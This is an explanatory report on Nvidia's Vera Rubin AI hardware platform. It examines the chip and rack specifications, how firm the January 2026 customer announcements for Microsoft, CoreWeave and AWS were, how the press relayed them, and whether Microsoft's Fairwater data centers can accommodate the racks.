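# The first announced customers for Nvidia's Vera Rubin: Microsoft's Fairwater sites, CoreWeave and Amazon

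## What is Vera Rubin, and what does a cloud company buy when it orders it?

Vera Rubin is Nvidia's computing platform for training and running artificial intelligence models. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, launched it on 5 January 2026 at CES, the electronics trade show in Las Vegas, as the successor to Blackwell, the generation of AI chips Nvidia was then selling. It is named after the American astronomer Vera Florence Cooper Rubin. In its launch release, Nvidia (2026) named companies it expected to use the platform early. They included Microsoft, which planned to install it in its Fairwater family of very large data centers; CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips; and Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business.

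There is no single Vera Rubin chip. Huang wrote as much in his letter to shareholders, in the annual report of Nvidia (2026): "Vera Rubin is not a chip." At launch it was a set of six chips that Nvidia had designed to work together:

- The Rubin GPU (graphics processing unit) does most of the arithmetic in an AI model.
- The Vera CPU (central processing unit) runs ordinary program code and keeps the GPUs supplied with data.
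- The NVLink 6 switch passes data between the GPUs inside one rack, a cabinet of computing equipment.
- The ConnectX-9 network card sends data out of the rack and receives it from other racks.
- The BlueField-4 data processing unit takes networking, storage and security chores off the other processors.
- The Spectrum-6 Ethernet switch joins racks to one another across a data center.

Nvidia has since added a seventh chip, which uses technology from the startup Groq to answer requests with very little delay. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* sorts the seven chips into five kinds of rack, including one full of CPUs and one for storage. Nvidia now markets all five under the Vera Rubin name. The January announcements about Microsoft centred on the main computing rack, the NVL72.

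### From one GPU to a cluster

A Rubin GPU consists of two large pieces of silicon in one package, with 288 gigabytes (GB) of very fast memory beside them. Nvidia rates it at 50 petaflops for inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests. One petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second. The rating applies only to four-bit numbers, a low-precision format that works well enough for many models after training. With 16-bit numbers, the same GPU reaches 4 petaflops, according to Nvidia's product page.

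Even at four bits, 50 petaflops is a best case. Chu, Patel and Nishball (2026), in *Vera Rubin*, a technical study for the research firm SemiAnalysis, put the GPU's speed at 35 petaflops without circuitry that finds zeros in the data and skips them. The gain from skipping depends on how many zeros a given model produces. They think the higher figure may be "purely marketing" and report that many engineers doubt the method will work well. The rating also matters less when a language model writes its answer than when it reads a long prompt. Calculation speed limits reading, but writing, which the model does one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, is usually limited by how fast the GPU can fetch data from its memory.

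Nvidia mounts two Rubin GPUs and one Vera CPU on a single board and calls the result a Superchip. The CPU has up to 1.5 terabytes (TB) of its own memory, which the GPUs can use through a direct link. This memory is slower than the GPUs' own but much larger. Chu and colleagues estimate that one board draws about 4,800 watts.

Each tray holds two Superchips, and an NVL72 rack holds 18 of these trays, for a total of 36 Superchips, or 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. Nine more trays hold the NVLink switches. *Behind the scenes at Nvidia's Engineering SuperLab*, a Tom's Hardware reporter's account of seeing racks running in Nvidia's lab, describes a spine of 5,000 copper cables at the back of the rack, more than two miles in total, that lets every GPU communicate with every other.

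That spine exists because the largest models do not fit on one GPU. A model with a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, takes up about 500 GB even at four bits each. Several GPUs have to share it and exchange intermediate results for every token. According to Nvidia's launch release, each GPU has 3.6 TB per second of NVLink capacity for this traffic. At that rate, a GPU can send and receive a combined total equal to its entire memory in under a tenth of a second. The 72 GPUs together have about 260 TB per second, the figure Nvidia quotes for the rack.

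Nvidia has since lowered some of these launch specifications. Its June 2026 datasheet repeated the 3.6 and 260 but marked all values as preliminary. By November the product page listed 3 TB per second for each GPU and 216 for the rack, about a sixth less, without giving a reason. Memory speed also fell, from 22 to 19.2 TB per second per GPU. That drop was less surprising because Chu and colleagues had written in February that memory suppliers were struggling to reach Nvidia's target and that early shipments would probably run closer to 20.

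Buyers join racks into clusters. Nvidia's own template, the DGX SuperPOD, connects 14 racks over a conventional high-speed network, according to Boyle's *NVIDIA DGX SuperPOD Sets the Stage for Rubin-Based Systems*. Cloud companies build much larger clusters. Nvidia estimates that a site with 100 megawatts of power can run 40,000 Rubin GPUs, which works out to roughly 555 racks.

| Unit | What it contains | Peak four-bit inference | GPU memory |
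|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin GPU | One package with two pieces of silicon | 50 petaflops | 288 GB |
| Superchip | 2 GPUs, 1 CPU | 100 petaflops | 576 GB |
| NVL72 rack | 36 Superchips (72 GPUs, 36 CPUs) | 3,600 petaflops | 20.7 TB |
| DGX SuperPOD | 14 racks (1,008 GPUs, 504 CPUs) | 50,400 petaflops | about 290 TB |

The units are easy to confuse, and Nvidia has changed how it counts GPUs. In 2025 it called the NVL72 rack the NVL144 because it counted each piece of GPU silicon separately. A company official explained in CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* that Nvidia went back to counting packages shortly before the launch to be consistent with Blackwell. Counted that way, an order for 1,000 Superchips includes 2,000 GPUs, or just under 28 racks.

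### Why buyers order racks

In principle a cloud company could buy GPUs and build its own machines around them. With Vera Rubin there is little room for that, and the first reason is speed. Data moves much faster inside the rack than out of it: on the June datasheet, NVLink carries 260 TB per second among the 72 GPUs while the rack's connections to the outside carry 28.8, a ratio of nine to one. (On the November figures it is a little under seven to one.)

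The gap matters most for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to only a few of their many specialised sub-networks. Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open model, has 384 of these experts and uses eight at a time, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026*. When the experts are spread over many GPUs, nearly every token creates traffic between the GPUs. If the GPUs sit in one rack, that traffic stays on NVLink and all 72 can work like one very large processor, but most of that advantage is lost if they are separated.

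A single Vera Rubin NVL72 rack can draw more than 200 kilowatts, Tom's Hardware reports. Its trays have no fans, so liquid carries off all the heat. In the Blackwell racks, fans removed about 15 percent of the heat from the computing trays. Coolant enters at the top of the rack, runs through metal plates on the chips and leaves at the bottom. Nvidia says the coolant can be as warm as 45°C when it enters, which allows outside air to cool it again without a refrigeration plant.

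A hall without liquid-cooling pipes and very heavy power feeds therefore cannot take the machine. Many data centers were in that position when the first Blackwell racks arrived, and Nvidia offered a version that spread the load over two cabinets. Chu and colleagues note that the Rubin rack comes in only one density. An operator can still cap the power in software. Nvidia supplies two default settings, 1,800 and 2,300 watts per GPU, and the higher one raises the rack's consumption by 20 percent for a much smaller gain in speed. The other option is a smaller product, the HGX Rubin NVL8, a server board with eight GPUs that works with ordinary x86 processors.

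Nvidia has tried hardest to simplify installation. Loose cables inside the Blackwell trays were a common cause of faults during assembly, so the new trays have almost none, and their modules plug directly into one another. Huang said at CES that this cut the assembly of a tray from two hours to five minutes. The rack travels to the site as a unit, and Nvidia claims that it powers on 47 minutes after the truck arrives. That figure is for one rack and excludes the building, the power supply, the coolant loop and the network between racks, all of which the buyer needs first.

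The buyer can change little of what Nvidia delivers. According to Chu and colleagues, customers can replace three parts of the computing tray: the BlueField-4 module, the management electronics and the power delivery module. They expect most of the largest clouds to swap the BlueField-4 for a cheaper card or one of their own design, and CoreWeave and smaller firms to keep it. So two clouds that both offer "Vera Rubin NVL72" have the same GPUs, CPUs and NVLink, but can have different equipment connecting the rack to the rest of the data center.

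### Between Nvidia and an AI developer

Nvidia designs the chips and the rack but leaves most of the assembly to server makers such as Foxconn and Wistron. Dell, HPE, Lenovo, Supermicro and Cisco also sell servers with Rubin chips under their own names. The finished racks go to companies with data centers, which fall roughly into two groups. Hyperscalers are the largest general cloud companies, namely Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle. AI clouds, or neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, Nebius, Lambda and Nscale, mainly rent out AI chips. Nvidia made a similar split in its results for the first quarter of fiscal 2027, putting public clouds and the biggest consumer internet companies under "Hyperscale" and other purpose-built AI data centers in a separate category.

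The chain ends with the AI labs and other developers who train models or sell access to them. Most of them rent hardware, and some also have their own.

"Customer" can therefore mean several things. In its annual filing for fiscal 2026, Nvidia separates direct customers, who buy from it, from indirect customers, who buy its products through another company. Both groups include cloud companies and AI model makers. A server maker may pay Nvidia for a rack that Microsoft will own and OpenAI will use, and all three could reasonably be called Vera Rubin customers. The January release listed AWS and CoreWeave as expected adopters alongside Dell, which builds servers, and Anthropic, which develops models.

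### The stages from chip to service

A chip goes through several stages between its launch and the day a developer can rent it. Companies tend to announce each stage, often in similar words.

Nvidia sends its chip designs to outside manufacturers and tests the parts they return. All six Rubin chips had reached this stage by the launch, Huang said in Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia CEO Says Rubin Chips Are on Track, Demand Is Strong* (2026), and customers were to deploy them in the second half of the year. RTÉ's *Nvidia CEO Huang says next generation of chips in full production* carries a Reuters report in which executives said AI companies were already trying the chips in Nvidia's laboratories. Nvidia used the phrase "full production" on the day of the launch, at least six months before any partner was due to have a product to offer.

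*Bring-up* means switching on the first complete system and getting it to run. In *validation*, which follows, engineers test whether the hardware, network and software work together under realistic workloads. In July 2026 Nvidia wrote that CoreWeave had become the first AI cloud to do both with an NVL72, after months of joint engineering. That claim requires only one working rack. StorageReview used "validation" differently in January, for tests of the individual chips, long before any cloud had a rack to test.

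The next category is *production systems delivered*, which are racks that a cloud company receives to use for paid work. In practice, this category overlaps with testing. Nebius received its first NVL72 in Finland in July, and Nvidia described it both as the first of many and as a way to check the whole system before customers used it. A company reported to "have" Vera Rubin may have one rack or many.

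In a *preview*, a cloud company lets selected customers use the new machines. In July, Google Cloud gave Ineffable Intelligence, a London startup, early access to the first of Google's A5X instances (an instance is a computer, or a share of one, that a cloud company rents out). The startup was already testing its software on Rubin GPUs while most Google customers could not order them.

*General availability* is the regular release, when the cloud company sells the service to customers at large and supports it as a normal product, though there may not be enough for everyone who asks. AWS reached this stage on 1 December 2026, almost eleven months after the launch, according to *NVIDIA and AWS Bring Vera Rubin to General Availability on Amazon EC2* (Buck, 2026). EC2 is Amazon's service for renting computers. Other companies are less exact about the label. Patrizio (2026) reported on 1 October,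 in *CoreWeave brings Nvidia Vera Rubin, AI tools to its cloud services*, that the NVL72 was available in CoreWeave's cloud, but "available" could mean that any customer could rent one that day or that only those who had reserved capacity could.

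## Which customers were named in January 2026, and how firm were the promises?

Nvidia's launch release of 5 January 2026 listed 26 companies that Nvidia expected to adopt Rubin, in alphabetical order from Amazon Web Services to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. It did not report an order from any of them. The words "order", "purchase" and "contract" do not appear in the text, so readers can judge how far each company had committed itself only from the verbs in the release.

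The verbs differ a good deal. Later in the release, Nvidia divided the same 26 names into eight cloud providers, five server makers and thirteen AI developers, and described each group more specifically. It also wrote separate sentences about Microsoft and CoreWeave.

| Nvidia's wording | Companies | Quantity | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| "will deploy" NVL72 racks | Microsoft | Hundreds of thousands of Superchips | None |
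| "will integrate" Rubin-based systems into its cloud | CoreWeave | None | From the second half of 2026 |
| "among the first cloud providers" to deploy Vera Rubin instances | AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave, Lambda, Nebius, Nscale | None | 2026 |
| "expected to deliver" servers based on Rubin | Cisco, Dell, HPE, Lenovo, Supermicro | None | None |
| "looking to" the platform | Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Cursor, Harvey, Meta, Mistral AI, OpenAI, OpenEvidence, Perplexity, Runway, Thinking Machines Lab, xAI | None | None |
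| "expected to adopt" Rubin | All 26 | None | None |

### Reading the verbs

Microsoft has the strongest verb and the only number. The number stands in the bullet-point summary at the top of the release, where Nvidia wrote that Microsoft's next Fairwater sites "will scale to hundreds of thousands" of Superchips. The fuller paragraph about Microsoft further down leaves it out. "Scale to" describes where a build-out ends, and Nvidia attached no year to it. Microsoft could install its first rack in 2026 and its last one several years later without contradicting a word. (By mid-March it had one rack running for tests, according to Converge Digest's *Microsoft Brings Up First NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 System* (2026).)

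In its own post on launch day, Microsoft (2026) argued at length that it had designed the power, cooling and networks of its Azure data centers with Rubin in mind, and that the new racks would fit without rework. It gave no number of racks, mentioned no order and set no date. Redmondmag's headline, *Microsoft Signals Azure Datacenter Readiness for NVIDIA Rubin Platform* (2026), describes the post accurately because Microsoft claimed only readiness.

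Nvidia wrote about "future" Fairwater sites, while Microsoft included the existing ones in Wisconsin and Atlanta. Microsoft's post also rated a Superchip at 50 petaflops and a rack at 3,600, but a rack holds 36 Superchips, so the two figures cannot both be right. Fifty petaflops is the rating of a single GPU, and a Superchip has two. If the release also called single GPUs Superchips, "hundreds of thousands of Superchips" could mean half as many GPUs as it appears to.

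The sentence about CoreWeave uses a weaker verb, "integrate", which could cover a very small installation. "Rubin-based systems" is also a looser term than NVL72, since the eight-GPU server board would qualify too. But the sentence gives a better start date, the second half of 2026, which anyone could check. CoreWeave's cloud had the NVL72 by 1 October, Patrizio reported.

Nvidia gave Amazon no sentence of its own, naming AWS only as one of eight clouds that would be "among the first" to deploy Vera Rubin instances in 2026. The phrase does little to set AWS apart, because the eight include all four of the big American clouds and four of the better-known AI clouds. Nvidia did not rank them, and according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Launches Next-Generation Rubin AI Compute Platform at CES 2026* (2026), they were still competing to be first. The year is more useful because it gave AWS a deadline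 of 31 December. AWS opened its service to customers thirty days before that.

Nvidia wrote that the AI developers were "looking to" Rubin to train larger models and to run them faster and more cheaply. That wording expresses little more than interest, since any AI developer wants the same from any new chip.

The weak phrase did not reliably indicate how large a customer's business would be. Meta's wording was no firmer than that of the startups listed around it, but six weeks later Nvidia announced that Meta was deploying "millions" of Blackwell and Rubin GPUs, as Huang recalled on Nvidia's *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) on 25 February. That total doesn't separate Rubin from Blackwell, but even if Rubin were a modest share, it could rival Microsoft's figure. On the same call Huang said Nvidia was still working toward a partnership agreement with OpenAI and that he believed they were close.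 Although such an agreement need not be an order for Rubin, the two companies still had important terms to settle seven weeks after OpenAI was listed.

### What the release leaves out

Apart from Microsoft's figure, Nvidia gave no quantities. It also gave no GPU or rack prices and no rental rates. It said partners' products would be available in the second half of 2026, but didn't say in which month each customer would receive racks.

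The list also left out who would pay. A server maker, a cloud provider and an AI developer can all count as customers for the same rack, so three names on the list can refer to one sale. For example, CIO Dive (2026) described OpenAI as a customer of CoreWeave in its report on the launch.

Three weeks later Nvidia and CoreWeave did publish figures, but for Nvidia's investment in its customer rather than for a chip order. On 26 January, CoreWeave (2026) announced that Nvidia had invested $2 billion in its shares at $87.20 each, or about 23 million shares, to help it build more than 5 gigawatts of AI data centers by 2030. Nvidia estimates 40,000 Rubin GPUs per 100 megawatts, so 5 gigawatts could power about two million. But the target runs for years beyond Rubin's launch and covers whatever chips CoreWeave has installed by then, so it is weak evidence of how many Rubin racks the company wanted.

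Some evidence suggests that buyers were still negotiating in January. Ben Bajarin, an industry analyst who attended Nvidia's question sessions at CES, reported that customer conversations about Rubin were then focused on 2027. His public summary, *NVIDIA CES 2026* (Bajarin, 2026), does not explain why. Customers may already have reserved the 2026 supply, or large buyers may plan a year or more ahead. In either case, a good part of Rubin's eventual sales had yet to be agreed when the release came out.

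The best sign of firm demand was indirect. On the February call, Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, reported that Nvidia had sharply increased its purchase commitments to suppliers to cover demand further ahead than usual. A company that commits money this way probably knows a good deal about what its customers intend to buy. Kress also expected 2026 sales to exceed the amount included in a $500 billion "revenue opportunity" for Blackwell and Rubin that Nvidia had described the year before. But that figure combines two generations of chips and all of Nvidia's customers, so it cannot show what Microsoft, CoreWeave or Amazon had agreed to take.

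### The legal text at the end

In a legal notice to investors at the end of the release, Nvidia classed its statements about product availability and partner arrangements as "forward-looking". It listed risks that could make actual results differ, including its dependence on outside manufacturers, faults in design or software, and changes in demand. It also disclaimed any obligation to update the statements.

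The paragraph follows *§ 78u–5* of the U.S. Code, a section of securities law that Congress passed in 1995. The section protects a company when a shareholder sues over a forecast that turned out to be false. The company is not liable if it labelled the forecast as forward-looking and gave meaningful warnings with it, or if the shareholder cannot prove that an executive officer made or approved the statement knowing it was false. Management's plans for its products count as forward-looking, and the section creates no duty to correct them later.

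This protection applies only to private lawsuits and excludes some situations, such as a company's initial public offering. It also covers only statements about the future, so it could cover Nvidia's expectation that AWS would deploy Rubin, but not its claim that Rubin was already "in full production".

The other paragraph matters more to anyone planning around the products. Nvidia wrote there that many of them were still "in various stages" and that it would offer them on a "when-and-if-available basis". It said that nothing above should be interpreted as a commitment, promise or legal obligation, that timing was at its sole discretion, and that it accepted no liability for late delivery or failure to deliver.

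Nvidia's January release was less binding than an order, which commits at least one side and usually both. If AWS had reached the end of 2026 without a single Rubin GPU, Nvidia's shareholders would have had little to sue over, provided that Nvidia believed what it said in January. A startup that had planned its year around renting Rubin GPUs from AWS could not have held Nvidia to the release, and Nvidia would not even have had to announce that the plan had changed.

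The small print is routine in American companies' announcements and is not evidence of doubt. Nvidia's February call opened with a spoken version of the same warning. The disclaimers also apply only to the release. If Microsoft or one of its server makers had signed a contract for Rubin by January, its terms would apply whatever Nvidia disclaimed in public. The release therefore cannot establish whether orders existed.

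The list was still believable, because large existing customers were very likely to buy the next generation too. Nvidia's five largest cloud and internet customers accounted for a little over half of its data center revenue, which Kress put at $194 billion for the fiscal year that ended in January. Microsoft wrote in its post that it had built the first and largest installations of both earlier generations of NVL72 rack. But investors arguably learned little from the list, because they could have guessed most of the names without any new agreement.

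### What the chief executives committed to

Nvidia's release included statements from twelve chief executives, including those of Microsoft, CoreWeave and AWS. The statements have some value as evidence because they come from customers, but they are also promotional, and the companies had good reason to keep them vague.

Mike Intrator of CoreWeave came closest to stating a plan. He called Rubin an important advance and wrote that "we're excited to add it to our platform", but he did not say when CoreWeave would add it or how much. The rest of his statement was about CoreWeave's software for running large clusters, which he said would let the company bring in new hardware quickly.

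Satya Nadella of Microsoft wrote as if the purchase were settled. "With the addition of NVIDIA Vera Rubin GPUs", he wrote, Microsoft would empower developers to work in new ways, a promise to developers that is too general to check. Neither Nadella nor Microsoft's own post repeated Nvidia's figure of hundreds of thousands, which was the only quantity given for any customer.

Matt Garman of AWS wrote that Rubin on AWS represented "our continued commitment to delivering cutting-edge AI infrastructure" with plenty of choice for customers. That is a commitment to good infrastructure in general, which AWS could have honoured with other chips, including the ones it designs itself. The word "commitment" appears only once more in the release, in the closing paragraph, where Nvidia warns readers not to interpret the release as one.

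In the three statements, the companies committed to having some Rubin hardware, but not to an amount or a date. All three statements would have held if each company had bought a single rack and rented it out. If a company had bought nothing, its chief executive would have looked foolish, Intrator most of all.

Some of the other nine were even looser. Musk's statement for xAI compared Rubin to a rocket engine and recommended it to anyone training large models, but didn't mention any plans of xAI's. Clay Magouyrk of Oracle wrote in the present tense about meeting customers' needs with vast data centers "powered by" Vera Rubin, though Nvidia had not yet shipped even a sample to a customer.

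### How the press passed it on

Stephen Nellis of the Reuters news agency, who was in Las Vegas for the speech, wrote what was probably the most widely used account. The American magazine Virginia Business and the Irish broadcaster RTÉ both ran it. Reuters' *Nvidia says next-gen Rubin AI chips in full production* (2026) opened with Huang's claims about production and speed, and gave much of its remaining space to Nvidia's competitors, the company's recent deal with Groq and its sales to China. The article's one sentence on customers reported that Nvidia had said CoreWeave would be among the first to have the new systems, and that it expected Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and Alphabet (Google's parent company) to adopt them as well.

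That is accurate, and Nellis made clear that the expectation was Nvidia's, but a reader would conclude that CoreWeave was ahead and that Microsoft and Amazon would follow later. The release puts all three among the first. It also uses its strongest verb for Microsoft and gives a number only for Microsoft, and Reuters included neither. The change probably came from Nvidia's own summary, which applied the words "among first" only to CoreWeave.

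Other outlets highlighted different customers. Constellation Research's *Nvidia touts Rubin platform production, hardware advances* (2026) picked out Microsoft and CoreWeave, the two cloud companies in Nvidia's summary. ServeTheHome named the four big clouds but not CoreWeave or the other AI clouds. CIO Dive reported that CoreWeave would be one of the first to offer Rubin, while Microsoft, AWS, Google, Oracle and OpenAI "are expected to utilize" it. It connected this to Microsoft's statement to investors the previous autumn that it would be short of computing capacity for its whole fiscal year. Given that shortage, Microsoft was almost certain to buy some new chips, however Nvidia worded the announcement.

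In *Nvidia rolls out its latest, greatest AI chip platform*, a Fortune newsletter item, Nusca (2026) named no buyers of Rubin. Nusca described Amazon, Google and Microsoft as customers that hoped to depend less on Nvidia by making their own chips. The item usefully corrects the release, which presents the same three companies only as partners.

Business Chief also made the promises sound firmer than Nvidia had. Its article *Jensen Huang's CES Spotlight* (2026) said Amazon and Microsoft were reportedly among the buyers due to receive Vera Rubin in the second half of 2026. Nvidia's release had said that partners would have products in that half of the year and, separately, that it expected Amazon and Microsoft to adopt the platform. The article combined these statements into a delivery schedule for named buyers. AWS and Microsoft were to offer Vera Rubin instances in 2026, but Nvidia had not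 promised either of them a shipment by any date.

### The AI companies testing chips in Nvidia's labs

Nvidia executives told Reuters that AI firms were already testing the new chips in Nvidia's own laboratories, which the release did not mention. This suggests a more advanced stage than "looking to the platform". Reuters did not name the firms or say how many there were, and its story gives no basis for assuming they were the thirteen AI developers on the list. It also did not report whether the firms were working with single chips or whole racks.

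This appears to conflict with Bloomberg's report of the same event, carried by Bloomberg Law, in which Huang said customers would "soon" be able to try the technology. The two accounts are consistent if they refer to different kinds of access. In early January, Nvidia's engineers were still bringing up the first systems in its labs, according to ServeTheHome, and a few outside firms could use the hardware there. Customers had to wait to try it on their own premises. Kress said on the February call that Nvidia had shipped its first Vera Rubin samples to customers earlier that week, seven weeks after the launch.

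Early access lets an AI developer run its own models on the new chips and find out which parts of its software break or run slowly, months before it has to serve paying users on them. The developer can also measure how many tokens per second a GPU produces with its own model and mix of requests, which determines how many GPUs it will need and what rent it can afford. The testers may also find faults while Nvidia still has time to fix them.

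Developers had a more specific reason to test Rubin. Nvidia claimed five times its predecessor's computing power for running AI models, though the chip has only 1.6 times as many transistors. Huang said at CES that the gain depended on a proprietary kind of data, which he hoped the rest of the industry would adopt. Reuters did not name the format, but it is presumably NVFP4, the four-bit number format behind the rating of 50 petaflops. A model that works well with longer numbers can lose accuracy when converted to four bits. The loss varies from model to model, so developers need to test their own models to measure it.

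The results of a January test would still have been provisional. The systems were new, the software was unfinished, and Nvidia later lowered the GPU's advertised memory speed. Good lab results did not guarantee that a production rack would perform as well in the autumn.

A test also doesn't commit a developer to buying. Reuters did not report that the firms had paid for access or agreed to buy anything afterwards. A developer may test a chip and reject it, or use the test to get a better price from another supplier. AMD, Nvidia's main rival in AI chips, announced new chips at the same trade show, and Nusca named OpenAI among their intended users. Even a developer that likes Nvidia's chip may never order from Nvidia, because it can rent the hardware from a cloud company, which would then be the buyer and may not have taken part in the test.

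Nvidia later named some AI companies that had received hardware. In July, 郑 (2026) reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai that OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX had received Vera CPUs in June (*英伟达披露Vera Rubin最新进展，芯片已交付OpenAI等企业*). Nvidia also sells these processors without the Rubin GPU, and they arrived five months after the tests that Reuters described. The names of the January testers remain unknown.

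## What is Fairwater, and why could it take Vera Rubin racks?

Fairwater is Microsoft's name for a family of data centers that it builds only for AI. The first two are in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, and near Atlanta, and Microsoft says it is building more of the same design elsewhere in the United States. Each site is meant to work as one enormous computer, unlike an ordinary cloud data center, which runs many separate programs for different customers. A Fairwater site could, for example, train a single model for OpenAI or for Microsoft's own researchers.

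Fairwater's design is unusual because of how AI models are trained. Mark Russinovich, Azure's chief technology officer, explained in Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* that each GPU works through its own slice of the training data and shares its result with all the others, and then they all update the model together. If one connection is slow, every other GPU has to wait. Microsoft therefore wanted the GPUs as close together as possible, which means a lot of electricity and heat in a small space. Vera Rubin uses even more electricity and produces even more heat.

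### The two sites

The Wisconsin site stands on land where the electronics maker Foxconn had planned to build a factory before abandoning the project. It covers 315 acres and has three buildings with 1.2 million square feet under roof, according to Microsoft's *Inside the world's most powerful AI datacenter* (2025). Storage has its own building, which is as long as five football fields. CRN's *Microsoft Unveils ‘World's Most Powerful AI Datacenter,' President Brad Smith Says* gives the power capacity as 337.6 megawatts.

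Microsoft has said that the site will hold "hundreds of thousands" of GPUs, which seems high for the first data center alone. At Microsoft's design figure of 140 kilowatts per rack, 337.6 megawatts could power about 2,400 Blackwell racks, or 174,000 GPUs, if none of it went to cooling or storage. The total would be somewhat higher if racks drew less than the maximum.

Workers began switching on equipment in April 2026, and the data center was fully operational by late June (Lehr, *Microsoft Finishes Constructing Mount Pleasant Data Center, Plans More*, 2026). Microsoft said this was ahead of schedule (w.media, *Microsoft's US$ 3.3 billion Wisconsin data center goes live ahead of schedule*, 2026). It must have been referring to an older schedule, because in September 2025 it had promised to bring the site online in "early 2026". Microsoft is building a second data center of similar size next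 door, to which it has committed another $4 billion, and expects to finish it in 2028.

Atlanta was the second Fairwater site but the first to open, in October 2025, and it has the same architecture as Wisconsin. Its size is harder to judge because Microsoft's two posts about it that November give the power per rack but no total for the site. Construction continued after the opening, and Converge Digest's *Microsoft Deploys Spectrum-X Ethernet and Blackwell GPUs at Fairwater* (2025) described it as accelerating across the two-site project.

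### Power and cooling

Microsoft designed its Atlanta site for about 140 kilowatts per rack and 1,360 kilowatts per row, according to its *Infinite scale* (2025). The row figure is probably for ten racks at 136 kilowatts each, since Microsoft's engineers say that a GB300 NVL72, a later type of Blackwell rack, produces 136 kilowatts of heat. The buildings have two storeys, so racks can be placed above and below each other as well as side by side, which shortens the cables between them. But Microsoft had to work out how to run pipes and cables between floors and support the weight of the upper floor.

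In Wisconsin, the liquid that cools the chips flows to long cooling "fins" on either side of the building, where 172 fans, each 20 feet across, chill it before it returns. The loop is closed, so very little water evaporates. This loop cools more than 90 percent of the site's capacity. The rest is conventional servers, which are cooled by outside air, with water used only on the hottest days.

The Atlanta site has a simpler power supply than most data centers. Microsoft left out the usual backup batteries, generators and second power feed for the GPUs because it considers the local grid reliable enough. It claims 99.99 percent availability, which allows about 53 minutes without power a year, for the price of 99.9 percent, which allows almost nine hours. An outage would still stop a training run, but this would do less harm than taking a website offline because the operator can restart the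 run from the last saved copy of the model.

Large training jobs also cause problems for the grid. Thousands of GPUs compute and then wait for data in unison, so the whole site's power demand swings sharply. Microsoft and its partners developed three remedies: software that gives the GPUs extra work during lulls, power limits that the GPUs enforce themselves, and on-site energy storage to absorb the remaining swings.

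### The network, inside and between sites

Within a Blackwell rack, each GPU can exchange 1.8 TB per second with the others over NVLink. Between racks, it gets 800 gigabits (0.1 TB) per second, one-eighteenth as much. Microsoft calls the network between racks "flat", meaning that data passes through few switches between any two GPUs.

A network this large is hard to keep flat. The Atlanta network has only two layers of switches. If each switch had 64 ports at 800 gigabits, a conventional two-layer network could join no more than 2,048 GPUs at full speed, because half the ports on every lower switch must connect to the upper layer. Microsoft says its design goes well past the conventional limit, to hundreds of thousands of GPUs, but doesn't explain how. One known method is to split each GPU's connection into several slower ones and run each of those on a separate parallel network.

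Microsoft chose Ethernet, the common networking standard, partly to avoid depending on one supplier, and runs its own operating system on the switches. Nvidia still gets some of the business through Spectrum-X, the equipment in Converge Digest's headline, which is its line of Ethernet products.

A separate fibre-optic network, the AI WAN (wide area network), connects the sites into what Microsoft calls an AI superfactory. The network has 120,000 miles of fibre, some new and some that Microsoft bought years ago and repurposed. Microsoft needs distant sites because no single location has enough land and electricity for the largest jobs.

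Wisconsin and Atlanta are roughly 700 miles apart, according to Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer*. Light in a glass fibre takes at least 5.6 milliseconds to cover that distance, about 11,000 times as long as it takes to travel through a 100-metre cable inside a building. Adding more fibre does not shorten the delay. Software can work around it by having the sites exchange results less often than neighbouring racks do, and Microsoft says it separates traffic according to what each part of a job needs. Microsoft did not report a training run that used both sites in either of its November posts, so "superfactory" then described what the network should make possible.

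### Would Rubin fit?

Rani Borkar, who heads Azure's hardware group, argued in Microsoft's post of 5 January 2026 that it would, and "without rework". Microsoft had published figures only for the Blackwell racks it was already running. Next to Rubin's they look like this:

| Per rack or GPU | Blackwell, as Microsoft installed it | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Power per rack | About 140 kW | More than 200 kW |
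| NVLink per GPU | 1.8 TB per second | 3.6 TB per second at launch, since lowered to 3 |
| Network outside the rack, per GPU | 800 gigabits per second | 1,600 gigabits per second |

A row that supplies 1,360 kilowatts can run ten Blackwell racks but only six Rubin racks at 200 kilowatts each. That needn't be a serious problem, because by Microsoft's count a Rubin rack is five times as fast as a GB200 rack, so six would have three times the rated speed of the ten they replaced. Microsoft could also cap the racks' power in software. But making room for Rubin by leaving four places in each row empty is different from building rows that supply more power.

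Borkar implied that the rows could now carry more power. She listed several years of work on the power system, including higher-rated busways (the metal bars that carry current along a row). But she didn't say how many kilowatts a row could now carry, which would settle the question. She also wrote that Nvidia's newest systems need "significant upgrades in power, cooling, and performance optimization", and cited Microsoft's experience with such upgrades as a reason for confidence. That is hard to reconcile with "without rework", unless she meant that Microsoft had already done the work.

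A building plan from the server maker Supermicro also supports the figure of 200 kilowatts per rack. The plan, published in June, allots 3.2 megawatts to 1,152 Rubin GPUs, according to Particle.news' *NVIDIA Unveils Vera Rubin Rack-Scale Platform for FP64 Simulation and AI* (2026). That is 16 racks at 200 kilowatts each.

**Heat.** More power per rack also means more coolant. If water warms by 10°C passing through the rack, a rack that gives off 136 kilowatts needs about 195 litres a minute, and one that gives off 200 kilowatts needs almost 290. The pipes, pumps and units that distribute coolant among the racks have to handle the larger flow. Borkar said that Microsoft had revised the cooling loops and enlarged the distribution units, but again gave no figures.

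Her case is stronger on cooling than on power, because Rubin accepts coolant at up to 45°C. Fairwater has what Microsoft calls the second-largest water-cooled chiller plant in the world, so it can supply much colder water than the racks require. Colder water can absorb more heat before it gets too warm, so the racks need less flow. A plant that Microsoft sized for Blackwell may therefore have considerable spare cooling capacity.

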